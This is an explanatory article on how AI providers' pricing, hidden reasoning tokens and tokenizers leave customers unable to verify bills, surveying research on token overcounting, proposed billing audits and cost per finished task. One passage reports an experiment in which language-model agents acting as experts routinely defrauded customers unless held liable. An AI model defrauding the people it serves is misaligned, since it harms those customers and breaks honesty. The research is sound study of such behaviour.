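# Why AI providers may profit from opaque prices, models and test scores, and who pays when the output is wrong

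## What can a buyer of AI output not see, and why would that matter to the seller?

Large language models are programs that generate text, code and other output in reply to a request. Most people and businesses that use them send requests over the internet to a provider, a company that runs a model and sells access to it. They pay by subscription or by the amount of text the model processes. Because the model runs on the provider's machines, the customer sees only the answer and the invoice, and has to rely on the provider's word about how much text the model generated, which model it was, who trained it and how often it gets such requests wrong.

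Economists call this asymmetric information. They have studied it for more than fifty years in used cars, insurance, medicine and repair work, using models to explain when a seller gains from a buyer's ignorance and when competition or reputation removes the gain. They can use these models to show that a company has a motive to mislead, but they would need technical analysis to tell whether it could do so unnoticed and evidence about that company to tell whether it has.

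### From prompt to invoice

When a business's software asks a model to write a short script, a program called a tokenizer first cuts the request into tokens, units of text that are often shorter than a word. For Anthropic's Claude models, one token is about four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to the company's *Pricing*. Providers charge separately for these input tokens and for the output tokens the model generates, and output costs more. In November 2026 Anthropic charged $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable generally available model, according to the product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

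Each developer can build its own tokenizer, so the same text can yield a different token count from each provider. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) found that counts vary too much, across tokenizers and kinds of text, for naive price comparisons to work. In *Token-as-a-Utility* (2026), the highest count for identical English text was 1.22 times the lowest; for Tamil and Khmer it was more than five times. Counts also vary between tokenizers from the same company. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) found that Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English under the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-4, and 1.57 times as many under the one for GPT-4o and later models. Anyone can download those two tokenizers and recount text they can see. Claude and Google's Gemini have no public tokenizer. Anthropic offers customers an estimate from its own servers, but this doesn't let them check the count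 independently.

Buyers can see even less of what they are paying for once the model starts work. Many current models generate reasoning tokens, in which they work through the problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced these tokens with its o1 models in September 2024, the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers paid for them as output but could not see them. OpenAI still charges for these hidden tokens. Its guide for software developers, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample usage record with 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024 were reasoning tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* lists GPT-5.5, the model the guide recommends, at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those rates, the request costs about 3.6 cents, of which 3.1 cents pays for text the customer never sees. If the model reaches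 the customer's output limit while it is still reasoning, the customer can pay and receive no visible answer.

*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured four OpenAI models of that time and found between 25 and 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token. Newer models may use more or fewer, but the large developers all bill for reasoning tokens. Google charges for the sum of output and "thinking" tokens, as *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes. Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that customers receive at most a summary of the reasoning, written by a different model, and that the billed count will not match the text in the response. Anthropic's recent models return no reasoning text by default, so customers see the token count but not the reasoning it includes.

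Subscriptions replace the token price with an allowance that is even harder to pin down. Most paying Anthropic subscribers have a limit that resets every five hours, plus weekly limits. How quickly they reach these limits depends on the model, the length and complexity of the conversation, the features in use and the effort setting. Anthropic's explanation of the limits gives no figure in tokens, and the company reserves the right to adjust them at its discretion. OpenAI brought back a five-hour limit on some kinds of work for Plus subscribers in August 2026, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). For business plans, OpenAI's credit rate card (2026) sets a price per token for some uses and per message for others. A message to GPT-6 costs 10 credits at medium, high or extra-high reasoning. When automatic routing is on, OpenAI's software can also move a request from a model that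 costs no credits to the 10-credit one, so the seller decides both which model answers and what the customer pays.

The company that bills a customer for a model may not be the one that runs it or the one that trained it. A developer trains a model, a provider runs it, and a reseller sells access to a model that another company runs or trained. The final customer may use the model through yet another firm's product. For example, Amazon Web Services (AWS) resells Claude, and AWS's *Extended thinking* repeats the rule that customers pay for the full reasoning, not the summary. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers, and its documentation, *Reasoning Tokens*, notes that some models do not return their reasoning. When that happens, the reseller cannot check the token count either.

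Billing detail can also be lost between the provider and the customer. Customers who buy Anthropic's own platform through AWS see a single line on their AWS bill, in units of one cent, and Anthropic directs them to its console for the breakdown. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility in services that work through a broker, where a bill could include one genuine receipt twice and leave out another.

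The end customer sees the request, the final output and whatever figures the seller reports. Sun and colleagues explain that the provider also has the full record of the generation, the true quantities and the identity of the models and tools behind the answer. Anthropic tells customers that it routes many flagged queries about cybersecurity and biology from Fable 5.2 to less capable models. An unannounced switch would be hard to spot, because a cheaper model can answer an easy question just as fluently and any model's answers vary from run to run. A model's origin is even harder to see, since a product's brand name need not reveal which base model its maker started from. A provider can also measure error rates by testing a model on thousands of cases with known answers, while the customer has only its own requests and often no correct answer to compare with.

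### When a buyer's ignorance pays the seller

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), the oldest of the relevant economic models, describes a used-car market in which owners know how good each car is and buyers know only the average. If quality ranges evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and 1.5 times that to a buyer, every sale could benefit both sides. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. The average car on offer then has a quality of 0.5 and is worth 0.75 to a buyer, who refuses to pay 1. At every other price, too, the average car on offer is worth less to buyers than it costs, so no cars are sold. In milder cases, bad products drive out good ones. An AI provider that spends more on running its models carefully faces this problem if customers cannot distinguish its service from a careless one and will pay only for average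 quality.

The AI market has not collapsed. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly volume on OpenRouter rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026. Akerlof's buyers learn nothing about an individual car before they pay, whereas an AI customer can often learn a good deal by trying its own tasks for a few cents. Independent testers also help, as do merchants who can judge the goods and guarantee them, a role Akerlof described. The lemons model fits better where customers choose an unknown seller based on price, or where mistakes emerge months later.

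A customer who tries a product before buying it learns little about what the seller will do afterwards, a problem known as hidden action or moral hazard. *Moral hazard and observability* (Bengt Holmstrom, 1979) analyses a principal who hires an agent and can observe the result but not the effort, when luck also affects the result. In one example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If the owner could observe the effort, the best contract would call for one unit of it. When the owner sees only how long the machine ran, the repairman puts in half a unit under the best available contract. An AI provider is in the repairman's position if it can save computing costs by answering with a smaller model than the one the customer paid for.

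A provider's incentives depend on how it charges. A provider that charges by the token gains from a higher token count, an incentive that *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) analyses formally. A provider that charges by the message or the month pays for every extra token itself, so it gains from doing less work. Repeat business weakens both incentives if customers would notice and leave. In Holmstrom's framework, the problem also disappears when the agent is indifferent to risk and can take payment by result. Where the problem persists, Holmstrom proved that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both parties better off. For AI, this implies that even a noisy check on token counts or model identity could benefit an honest provider as well as its customers.

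Holmstrom's principal can at least see how the work turned out. Michael Darby and Edi Karni's *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973) describes qualities that a buyer cannot easily judge even after use, such as whether a car really needed the repair. Economists call products with such qualities credence goods. Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) distinguishes three kinds of fraud in these markets: a seller can supply more than the customer needs, supply too little, or charge for something it never supplied. A customer who receives a sound summary of a contract after 20,000 reasoning tokens cannot tell whether 2,000 would have been enough. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory, markets can still produce honest service if customers can verify what they received or hold the seller liable for an inadequate result, provided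 that some other conditions also hold, such as customers being alike.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tested these conditions in experimental credence-goods markets, with language models or humans as the experts and customers. In one-off dealings between AI agents, only liability made the market work. Without it, AI experts always defrauded their customers unless the experimenters had explicitly given them some regard for others. Without liability, human markets did much better than AI markets. The result illustrates how much honest trade can depend on motives other than profit, but it is not evidence of how AI companies behave, which mostly sell to repeat customers. Reputation restrains those companies unevenly, and *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points to a growing number of small providers that have less of it to lose. Easy checks on the output help with part of the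 problem, since a customer can test whether a piece of code works, but not whether it took as many tokens as the bill states.

Sellers can also profit from prices that are public but hard to work out. *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet* (Glenn Ellison and Sara Fisher Ellison, 2009) examines shops that sold computer memory through a price-comparison site. The shops listed a basic module at a very low price and then steered visitors towards better versions and extras, which protected their margins even though comparing the listed prices took almost no effort. *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, 2006) explains why competition may not end this. If enough buyers overlook the cost of ink, manufacturers sell printers cheaply and earn their money on cartridges. A rival gains little by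 warning buyers, because those who understand the scheme can buy the cheap printer and spend less on ink. In the AI market, a low price per million tokens may attract a customer whose bill depends mostly on how many reasoning tokens each task uses. The tactic stops being profitable once enough buyers compare the full cost of a finished task, or once independent testers publish that cost.

The cost of producing a token varies widely, so a complicated price list is not in itself a sign of this tactic. In September 2026 OpenAI listed 32 separate token prices for one model, GPT-6 Astra, depending on text length, whether earlier input was reused and speed of service. *Token-as-a-Utility* calculated that on one model an output token costs 22.5 times as much to produce when a single request occupies the hardware as when 70 requests share it. Only the provider can see how many requests are sharing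 the hardware.

### Honest reasons for secrecy

Providers have reasons other than deception to hide how their systems work, and Sun and colleagues accept several. Raw reasoning is long and full of false starts, and most users would find it a nuisance. It also contains methods that competitors could copy, and it can help people write jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. Hiding the internals lets a developer replace models and tools without forcing customers to change their software. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists user privacy as well as protection against copying and jailbreaks. Anthropic says it returns only summaries of the reasoning to prevent misuse, and some of its models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

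These reasons make a good case for withholding the text of the reasoning. The case for withholding a tokenizer is weaker, since OpenAI has published some of its own and still sells access to its models. The reasons hardly apply to withholding the name of the model that answered.

Even a practice with an honest purpose can leave the customer unable to check the service. Hoque and colleagues observe that an auditor of such a service can inspect only the proofs that the provider supplies. For example, Anthropic's servers return the model's full reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back unchanged so that the model can continue a conversation. Sun and colleagues call this a significant advance. The encryption prevents competitors from copying the reasoning, but it also prevents customers from counting the tokens in it, even though they hold a complete encrypted copy.

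## Could a provider bill for tokens it never generated?

A provider that charges by the token also counts the tokens. If it reported more tokens than its model generated, customers would pay more for the same answers, and most could not prove it. Researchers have calculated how much a provider could gain this way, worked out what kind of price would remove the incentive, and designed audits to detect false counts. Their results show that providers have a motive and an opportunity to overcount, but not that any company has done so on purpose. The evidence from real services is limited and could have innocent explanations.

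### Why the same text can have several token counts

A tokenizer's vocabulary includes whole words, parts of words and single characters, so there are usually several ways to split the same word into tokens. In an example from *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, a customer asks for the oldest city in the world, and the model answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could claim that the model used four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge the customer twice as much for the same word.

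The paper treats this as a case of hidden action, like Holmstrom's repairman, with the customer as principal and the provider as agent. In the standard theory the principal designs the contract. Here the provider sets the price, which leaves the customer with less leverage. The provider's profit on an answer is:

*profit = revenue from the reported tokens − cost of generating the actual tokens − cost of misreporting*

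With a fixed price per token, a provider's revenue rises with every token it reports, but its generation cost depends only on the tokens the model actually produced. The provider therefore earns the full price on a token it invents, compared with the price minus the cost of generation on a real one. If nobody checks the report, inventing tokens costs the provider almost nothing. The customer receives the same text either way, so they can't detect the false report from the answer alone.

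Competition can make overreporting tokens more tempting. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens and a rival offers the same model for $8. If the rival reports 25% more tokens than the model generated, it earns as much per answer as the honest provider while attracting customers who compare prices per token. Customers who ran the same work through both services and compared the total bills would see no saving.

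### How much could a provider add without raising suspicion?

A customer who knows only the text and the token count has little basis for disputing the four-token version of "Damascus". It would help if the provider also had to disclose each token's probability. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, and the provider's software then draws one. Providers commonly use top-p sampling, which restricts the draw to the most likely tokens. With p set to 0.95, the software draws only from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. A customer who had the probabilities could check whether each reported token belonged to that group. If one did not, the model could not have generated it, and the customer would have grounds to contest the bill.

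A dishonest provider facing this check would want to split the text into as many tokens as possible while ensuring that every token passes. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proves that finding this split is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case efficiently and most computer scientists doubt one exists. The proof shows that a method that always found the longest split quickly could also be used to quickly decide whether a route through a network can visit every point exactly once, which is a classic hard problem.

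This protects customers only partly, because a dishonest provider can profit from any longer split, not just the longest. The researchers showed this by running five open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, on 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. With the smallest Llama model, a provider could overcharge by up to 11.2% when p was 0.99, 1.8% when it was 0.95 and 0.28% when it was 0.90, without reporting any token the customer could prove impossible.

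The overcharging was also profitable under a wide range of conditions. Making sure that a false count would pass the check took about as much energy as generating two to six tokens, depending on the model, while the answers were 200 to 300 tokens long. When p was 0.99, the provider's profit rose by more than 10% whatever its original margin. Providers with thin margins gained the most proportionally, so the temptation to overcharge would be greatest in the most competitive parts of the market.

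The headline figure comes from conditions that favour the provider. The researchers ran the models at a temperature of 1.3, which makes unlikely tokens more common and suits creative writing. The overcharging worked at temperatures above 1.0, but the gain was small under the stricter sampling settings. The researchers did not test the large proprietary models that most businesses buy, although they see no reason why those would behave differently.

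The experiment also assumes more openness than customers can count on. Providers may be reluctant to disclose token probabilities, because competitors can use them to learn how a model works. Without those probabilities, a provider could report any false split that the customer would believe. A customer who can download the tokenizer could recount the tokens and spot a doubled bill at once. A recount would not settle a dispute over one or two per cent, because a model does not always use the tokenizer's standard split. The provider could also publish a tokenizer that differs from the one its model uses.

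### A price that depends only on characters

Another approach is to set prices so that the provider can never gain by misreporting how the text was split into tokens. Economists call such prices incentive-compatible. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* examines additive prices, in which each token has its own price and the bill is the sum. It proves that an additive price is incentive-compatible only if it depends solely on the characters in the text.

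If two ways of splitting the same text into tokens had different prices, a provider could report the more expensive split whenever the model generated the cheaper one, and keep the difference. To prevent this, every split of a given text must cost the same. One possible split treats each character as a separate token, since most tokenizers have single characters in their vocabulary. If a text's price is the sum of its tokens' prices, that split costs the sum of the prices of its characters, so every other split must cost that much too. Charging by the character also stops the provider from raising the bill by splitting the text differently, because the characters stay the same.

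A flat price per token fails this test if the vocabulary contains any token longer than one character. "Dam" costs one unit as a single token and three units as "D", "a" and "m". If every character has the same price, the only incentive-compatible scheme is what the paper calls pay-per-character.

For a worked example, take a price of $30 per million output tokens and text that averages four characters per token. At that average, the equivalent price is $7.50 per million characters. A customer who received the answer "Damascus" a million times would pay the following amounts:

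| Split the provider reports | Tokens | Bill at $30 per million tokens | Bill at $7.50 per million characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam, ascus | 2 | $60 | $60 |
| Da, ma, s, cus | 4 | $120 | $60 |
| D, a, m, a, s, c, u, s | 8 | $240 | $60 |

Charging by the character exposes the provider to uneven margins, because its costs still depend on tokens. Suppose it spends $18 to generate a million tokens. At $30 per million tokens, its margin is 40% whichever tokens it generates. At $7.50 per million characters, a million copies of "ascus" bring in $37.50, a margin of 52%, while a million copies of "Dam" bring in $22.50, a margin of 20%. A million copies of the single letter "s" would bring in $7.50, a loss of $10.50.

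The provider can still keep its average margin. To set a price per character, it takes a sample of past answers, divides the number of tokens in each by the number of characters, averages the results and multiplies that average by its old token price. The researchers set a price this way from answers to 600 prompts in several languages and applied it to answers to 600 others. The average margin held, and with the smallest Llama model, 92% to 94% of answers remained profitable, depending on whether the original margin was 20%, 40% or 60%.

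The unprofitable answers tended to be in languages that the tokenizer cuts into many short pieces. Margins fell for Russian and Chinese and rose slightly for English and Spanish. Pay-per-character would therefore shift some of the extra cost of token pricing from speakers of those languages to the provider. The provider could avoid this by charging more for a Chinese character than for a Latin letter, since the proof still holds when characters have different prices. Either way, the provider would profit from a tokenizer that packs more text into each token. Under token pricing, a tokenizer that cuts text into more pieces raises the customer's bill, even if the provider announces the change.

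With pay-per-character pricing, a provider could still earn more by getting its model to write longer answers, as it can when charging per token, but the customer could at least see the extra text.

### Why the remedy fails for hidden reasoning

The proof assumes that the customer knows which characters the model generated. This is reasonable for an answer on the customer's screen, where the provider can misreport how the text was split into tokens but not the text itself. When the reasoning is hidden, the customer has no text to check the bill against. A provider that could claim 10,000 reasoning tokens instead of 1,000 could just as easily claim 40,000 characters instead of 4,000.

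That leaves most of the bill unprotected. In OpenAI's sample usage record, a price per character would protect only the 162 visible output tokens, 14% of the total. A provider could instead charge only for the characters in the visible answer, at a rate high enough to cover the reasoning. It would then gain nothing by overstating the reasoning, but it could save money by cutting the reasoning short, as could a provider that charges by the message.

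One run of OpenAI's o3 model on ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, hidden reasoning accounted for more than 60% of that cost, so overstating the hidden tokens by 30% could have added more than $12,000 to the bill.

Sun and colleagues distinguish between two ways to inflate a reasoning bill. A provider can overstate the number of tokens, or it can pad the reasoning with repetition and filler so that the count is correct but the customer pays for useless text. An audit that only counts tokens would miss padding. Padding would also be hard to detect from the total, because the amount of reasoning varies widely between tasks and even between two runs of the same prompt. When the researchers trained simple neural networks to predict the length of the reasoning,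 only 20% to 29% of the predictions came within 25% of the true figure.

### Three proposed audits

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes an audit that lets the provider keep its reasoning private. The provider turns each reasoning token into a numerical fingerprint that reflects its meaning. It combines the fingerprints in a hash tree, which yields one short code for the whole collection, and gives that code to an independent auditor. If the provider later altered a fingerprint, it would no longer match the code. The auditor checks a random sample of fingerprints against the code to test whether the bill agrees with the number of tokens the provider recorded. To catch padding, the auditor also uses small neural networks to judge whether the sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether that passage is relevant to the answer.

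In tests on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, CoIn detected up to 94.7% of inflated records when there were three fabricated tokens for every real one, which would quadruple the reasoning bill. When the provider forged 10% of the tokens, CoIn detected 40.1% of inflated records. The researchers argue that a provider has less reason to cheat on such a small scale. That is true of a single request, but an extra 10% on every customer's reasoning would be worth a great deal to a large provider.

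CoIn can also flag honest providers. When tested separately, its check of tokens against their passages accepted 82.9% of genuine material, and its check of passages against answers accepted 87.9%. Genuine reasoning includes false starts that contribute nothing to the final answer, so any test of relevance will reject some of it. If an audit flags a provider, the customer can ask it to justify the charge by disclosing the original reasoning, which the provider wanted to keep private. The audit also requires the provider's agreement to take part.

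PALACE, the system in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, needs less cooperation from the provider because it estimates the number of reasoning tokens from the prompt and answer alone. It flags a bill that is too far from the estimate. The researchers trained small language models on examples that included the prompt, full reasoning and answer, with specialised versions for mathematics, coding, medicine and general questions. A separate program chooses which version handles each request.

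An estimate counted as correct if it fell within 33% of the true token count. The best version reached 88% on general questions, but the best results in mathematics, coding and medicine were between 60% and 65%, and the weakest version scored 34% on coding. With a tolerance that wide, a provider could overstate the reasoning tokens by 20% and often escape notice on a single request. Errors partly cancel out over many requests. For one version, the estimated total was 6% to 7% off for general questions, mathematics and coding, and 14% off for medicine. The method is therefore better suited to checking a month of usage than one disputed charge. To set it up for a proprietary model, the auditor would need sample reasoning from the provider.

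Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for the "Damascus" problem, in which the customer can see the text but not how the model split it. The auditor uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would use, on average, to produce a given text, and compares this with the number the provider reports. One answer proves little, so the auditor keeps a running score. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the auditor multiplies it by

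*1 + λE*

where *E* is the reported count minus the estimated count and *λ* is a small number that determines how much weight each answer carries. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. If the provider overcounts, the score grows like compound interest. For the smallest Llama model, the researchers set *λ* at 0.07. If every answer contained two excess tokens, the score would grow by 14% each time and pass 20 at the twenty-third answer. Raising the alarm only when the score passes 20 keeps the chance of accusing an honest provider below 5%, however long the audit continues.

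In simulations, the test caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers. It raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each simulated honest provider. Customers could submit saved answers and token counts, so the test might still catch a provider that stopped overcounting when it heard about an audit.

The statistical guarantee is stronger than anything CoIn or PALACE can offer, but it covers only text the auditor can read, and the auditor needs access to the model. Anyone can get that access for open-weight models, so the test would work best on the small companies that run such models for others. For proprietary models, a regulator would probably have to compel the developer to grant access. Artola Velasco and colleagues point to a provision in the EU's AI Act that gives authorities access to the source code of high-risk systems when other checks have failed. However, *Is Your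 LLM Overcharging You?* notes that the Act is mainly about safety and fundamental rights, not accurate billing.

In 2026 Hoque and colleagues found that a dishonest provider can defeat all three audits because it supplies the evidence itself. Financial auditors can confirm a company's cash balance with its bank, but auditors of hidden reasoning have no comparable outside source. A sealed record can show that the provider has not changed its account since sealing it, but not that the account was true.

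The audits could still help find software errors and crude overcharging, but passing one does not prove that a provider's bill is honest. More recent proposals try to tie the token count to the computation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) would require the provider to prove that it ran a small random sample of requests correctly. Du and colleagues link each charge to a particular run of a registered model, which added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request in their tests.

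### Evidence from real services

The experiments on false counts used simulated dishonest providers, so they cannot show how often real companies miscount, or whether any do. One objection to this research is that a provider would have to break its own terms of service and risk its reputation for a modest gain. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* replies that firms in other industries have taken such risks when the incentive was strong enough, and cites carmakers that falsified emissions data and banks that manipulated financial markets. These cases are a good reason not to rely on reputation alone, but they don't show how common the problem is among AI companies.

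The closest thing to a field test looked for a different practice, in which a service secretly makes the model write more than it otherwise would. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) audited 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models, assuming that the services counted tokens correctly. They put 20 multiple-choice questions to each service twice, once as written and once with an added request for a longer response. The request normally makes the answer noticeably longer, but it makes much less difference if the service has already stretched its answers.

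The audit flagged 7 of the 15 services. Chen and colleagues stress that this is not conclusive evidence of deliberate manipulation, because they could not see how the services were set up. The flags may also reflect differences between models. The audit flagged none of the four services that offered the older GPT-4o mini but 7 of the 11 that offered other models, and six of those seven scored exactly at the threshold. The researchers had set the threshold using open-weight models, on which false alarms averaged less than 2% but reached 7.3% in one configuration. If newer GPT models respond less to a request for length, the test could flag honest services. The test also assumes that customers can see every token they pay for as output, which may not be true of models that reason before they answer. Running the test on the same models bought directly from OpenAI would help to distinguish these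 explanations from manipulation.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier audits that found billing deviations of up to 62.8% at commercial gateways, which are resellers that give customers access to many companies' models through one account. The size of these deviations does not show what caused them. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) lists several ways a gateway's bill can differ from actual usage. A gateway may charge for cached tokens, which are parts of earlier input that the provider has stored and can reuse cheaply. This could be an error or an undisclosed pricing policy. A gateway may also add tokens that no model processed, which is harder to explain innocently if it happens repeatedly.

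Gateways should be easier to investigate than companies that run their own models. When a gateway passes on a request, the provider that runs the model counts the tokens itself and bills the gateway. An investigator could compare that bill with the one the gateway sent its customer, and the gateway would control only the second.

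## Why is the listed price a poor guide to the bill?

A provider can charge more for the same work without changing its price list or misreporting token counts. The bill depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, and the provider influences that number through its tokenizer, how much its models reason and its default settings. Price lists show only the price per token. Subscribers often have less information, because a provider may describe one plan's allowance only as a multiple of another's.

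### A new tokenizer at the old price

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 with a new tokenizer but at the same price as Opus 4.6, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. In the announcement, quoted in *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic said that the tokenizer improved how the model processed text but could turn the same input into roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. At the top of that range, documents that used to cost $5 to send would cost $6.75.

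Willison checked this with Anthropic's token-counting service. The Opus 4.7 system prompt, the standing instructions that Anthropic gives the model, took 5,039 tokens under the old tokenizer and 7,335 under the new one, or 1.46 times as many. A 30-page PDF took only 1.08 times as many tokens under the new tokenizer. Based on the system prompt's count, Willison expected Opus 4.7 to be around 40% more expensive to use.

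*Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, by OpenRouter's Justin Summerville, examined more than a million requests from customers who had mostly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to 4.7. OpenRouter records the provider's token count for every request and also makes its own, counting four ordinary characters as one token. Its own method stayed the same when Anthropic's tokenizer changed, so comparing the two counts isolates the effect of the new tokenizer. Opus 4.7 used 32% to 45% more tokens for the same amount of text. Real bills rose by less, 12% to 27%, for prompts of more than 2,000 tokens and fell by 1.6% for shorter ones.

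Summerville's token counts are close to Willison's count for the system prompt. The costs differ because a bill also depends on the length of the answers and on discounts for repeated input. With short prompts, the typical answer shrank from 302 tokens to 114 by OpenRouter's count, which canceled the effect of the tokenizer. With prompts of more than 10,000 tokens, answers became 13% to 30% longer, which added to the cost.

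Summerville credits caching with absorbing most of the extra tokens in long prompts. In a long coding session, the customer's software resends the earlier conversation with each request, and Anthropic charges 90% less for the parts its servers have stored. If the conversation takes 100,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 133,000 under the new one, sending it without caching would cost 50 cents before the change and 66.5 cents after. With caching, it would cost 5 cents before and 6.65 cents after. The increase is much smaller in cents, but the cost still rises by a third. The average bill rose by less than the token count, so customers probably also took a larger share of their input from the cache after they switched. A customer whose habits stayed the same may have seen a bigger increase than Summerville's averages suggest.

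Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* puts the average increase at 17%, based on 17,000 people who switched models in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Jellyfish, which analyses the work of software teams, used a statistical model to adjust for the amount and type of work each developer did. The increase was smaller for developers whose sessions involved more reasoning.

Anthropic announced the new tokenizer and published a range for its effect, so Jellyfish is unfair in one respect to call the change a quiet price rise. Willison still listed Opus 4.6 among the current models, so customers did not have to switch at once. But the range was too low for some text, including the system prompt and probably many of the shorter prompts in OpenRouter's data. Customers also could not work out the effect on their own bills from the price list, which had not changed.

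Subscribers would have found the new tokenizer's effect even harder to measure, because Anthropic changed their limits soon afterwards. In May 2026 it doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code, and a promotion raised the weekly limits by half from 13 May until the end of August (*Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026). These increases were larger than any likely rise in token counts. Anthropic attributed the doubling to new computing capacity, including a deal with SpaceX, and not to the tokenizer. Because Anthropic doesn't express the limits in tokens, subscribers could not tell how much of the extra allowance the new tokenizer used.

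### What a finished task costs

A customer choosing between models needs to know what it costs to get the work done:

*cost per finished task = total spent on all attempts ÷ number of tasks completed correctly*

This measure accounts for the tokenizer, the hidden reasoning and the failed attempts, which the price per token leaves out. In *The Price of Thinking*, the economist Yeabin Moon (2026) calculated it for three models in July 2026, using the 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The models ran at their default settings, and Sonnet 5 attempted each problem five times.

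| Model | Correct answers | Average cost per attempt | Cost per correct answer | Median attempt | Most expensive attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28 of 30 | $0.023 | $0.025 | $0.018 | $0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 137 of 150 | $0.070 | $0.077 | $0.041 | $0.53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 30 of 30 | $0.216 | $0.216 | $0.105 | $1.99 |

A correct answer from Fable 5 cost nearly nine times as much as one from Terra. Fable 5 also solved the two problems that Terra missed. It cost $5.78 more for the whole set, or $2.89 for each additional correct answer. With only 30 problems, the difference in accuracy could be luck. Even if it is real, whether an additional correct answer is worth $2.89 depends on what a wrong answer would cost the customer, which the cost per correct answer does not include.

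The last two columns show how hard it is to budget from a few trial runs. Fable 5's most expensive attempt cost 19 times as much as its median attempt, although every problem came from the same examination. A customer who estimated the total by trying five problems and multiplying the bill by six could easily have missed the expensive ones.

Default settings also make the bill harder to predict. Most reasoning models have an effort setting that affects how much they reason. If the customer doesn't choose a level, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models use medium effort, while Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 use high. A customer who sends the same request to each company without choosing a level therefore buys different amounts of reasoning.

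Moon's main experiment compared Sonnet 5 with the setting left out and with it explicitly set to high. According to Anthropic's documentation, the two should be equivalent, but the explicit setting cost about one cent (15%) more per attempt. The uncertainty was wide, from 0.2 to 2 cents, and the software always queued the explicit request first, which may have affected the result. Moon found no clear difference in accuracy but could not rule out a gain of up to 4.7 percentage points. The result is too narrow to support a claim about Anthropic's pricing in general, but it suggests that a careful reader of the documentation could misjudge the bill.

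A model with a lower listed price can cost more to use if it uses enough extra tokens. Moon cites research that compared eight models in pairs on twelve kinds of task. In about a third of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% lower than GPT-5.4's, but it cost 38% more across all the tasks. On tasks that needed only one answer, the main reason for these reversals was the number of reasoning tokens. When models worked as agents, carrying out a job over many steps, the number of steps and the amount of text carried between them also mattered.

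A model with a higher price per token can also produce a lower bill. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged 67% more per token than for its Sonnet model. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that Opus needed 76% fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 on Sonnet cost about 40 cents on Opus.

Independent testers have begun to publish figures that make these comparisons easier. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) started reporting a cost per task for every model it tests. It divides the total cost of running the model through its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, by the number of tasks. The total includes cached tokens, and the number of tasks includes those the model got wrong. A cheap model that often fails can therefore look like a bargain, so the cost is best read alongside the test score.

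Anthropic's most expensive models are a recent example of why the listed price is a poor guide to the bill. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice as much as Opus, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more*. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of reading cached input by three quarters, from $1 to 25 cents per million tokens. By November, it was charging $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2, 20% less than for Fable 5. A customer following the price list might have expected each new version to be cheaper to use.

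In September, Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 at its highest effort setting and found that it cost $3.76 per task, compared with $3.14 for Fable 5. The newer model generated about 1.7 times as many output tokens, which more than cancelled the saving on cached input. Without the price cut, a task would have cost about $5.16. Customers did get a better model for the extra money, as Fable 5.1 scored 53 on a later version of Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5 scored 50.

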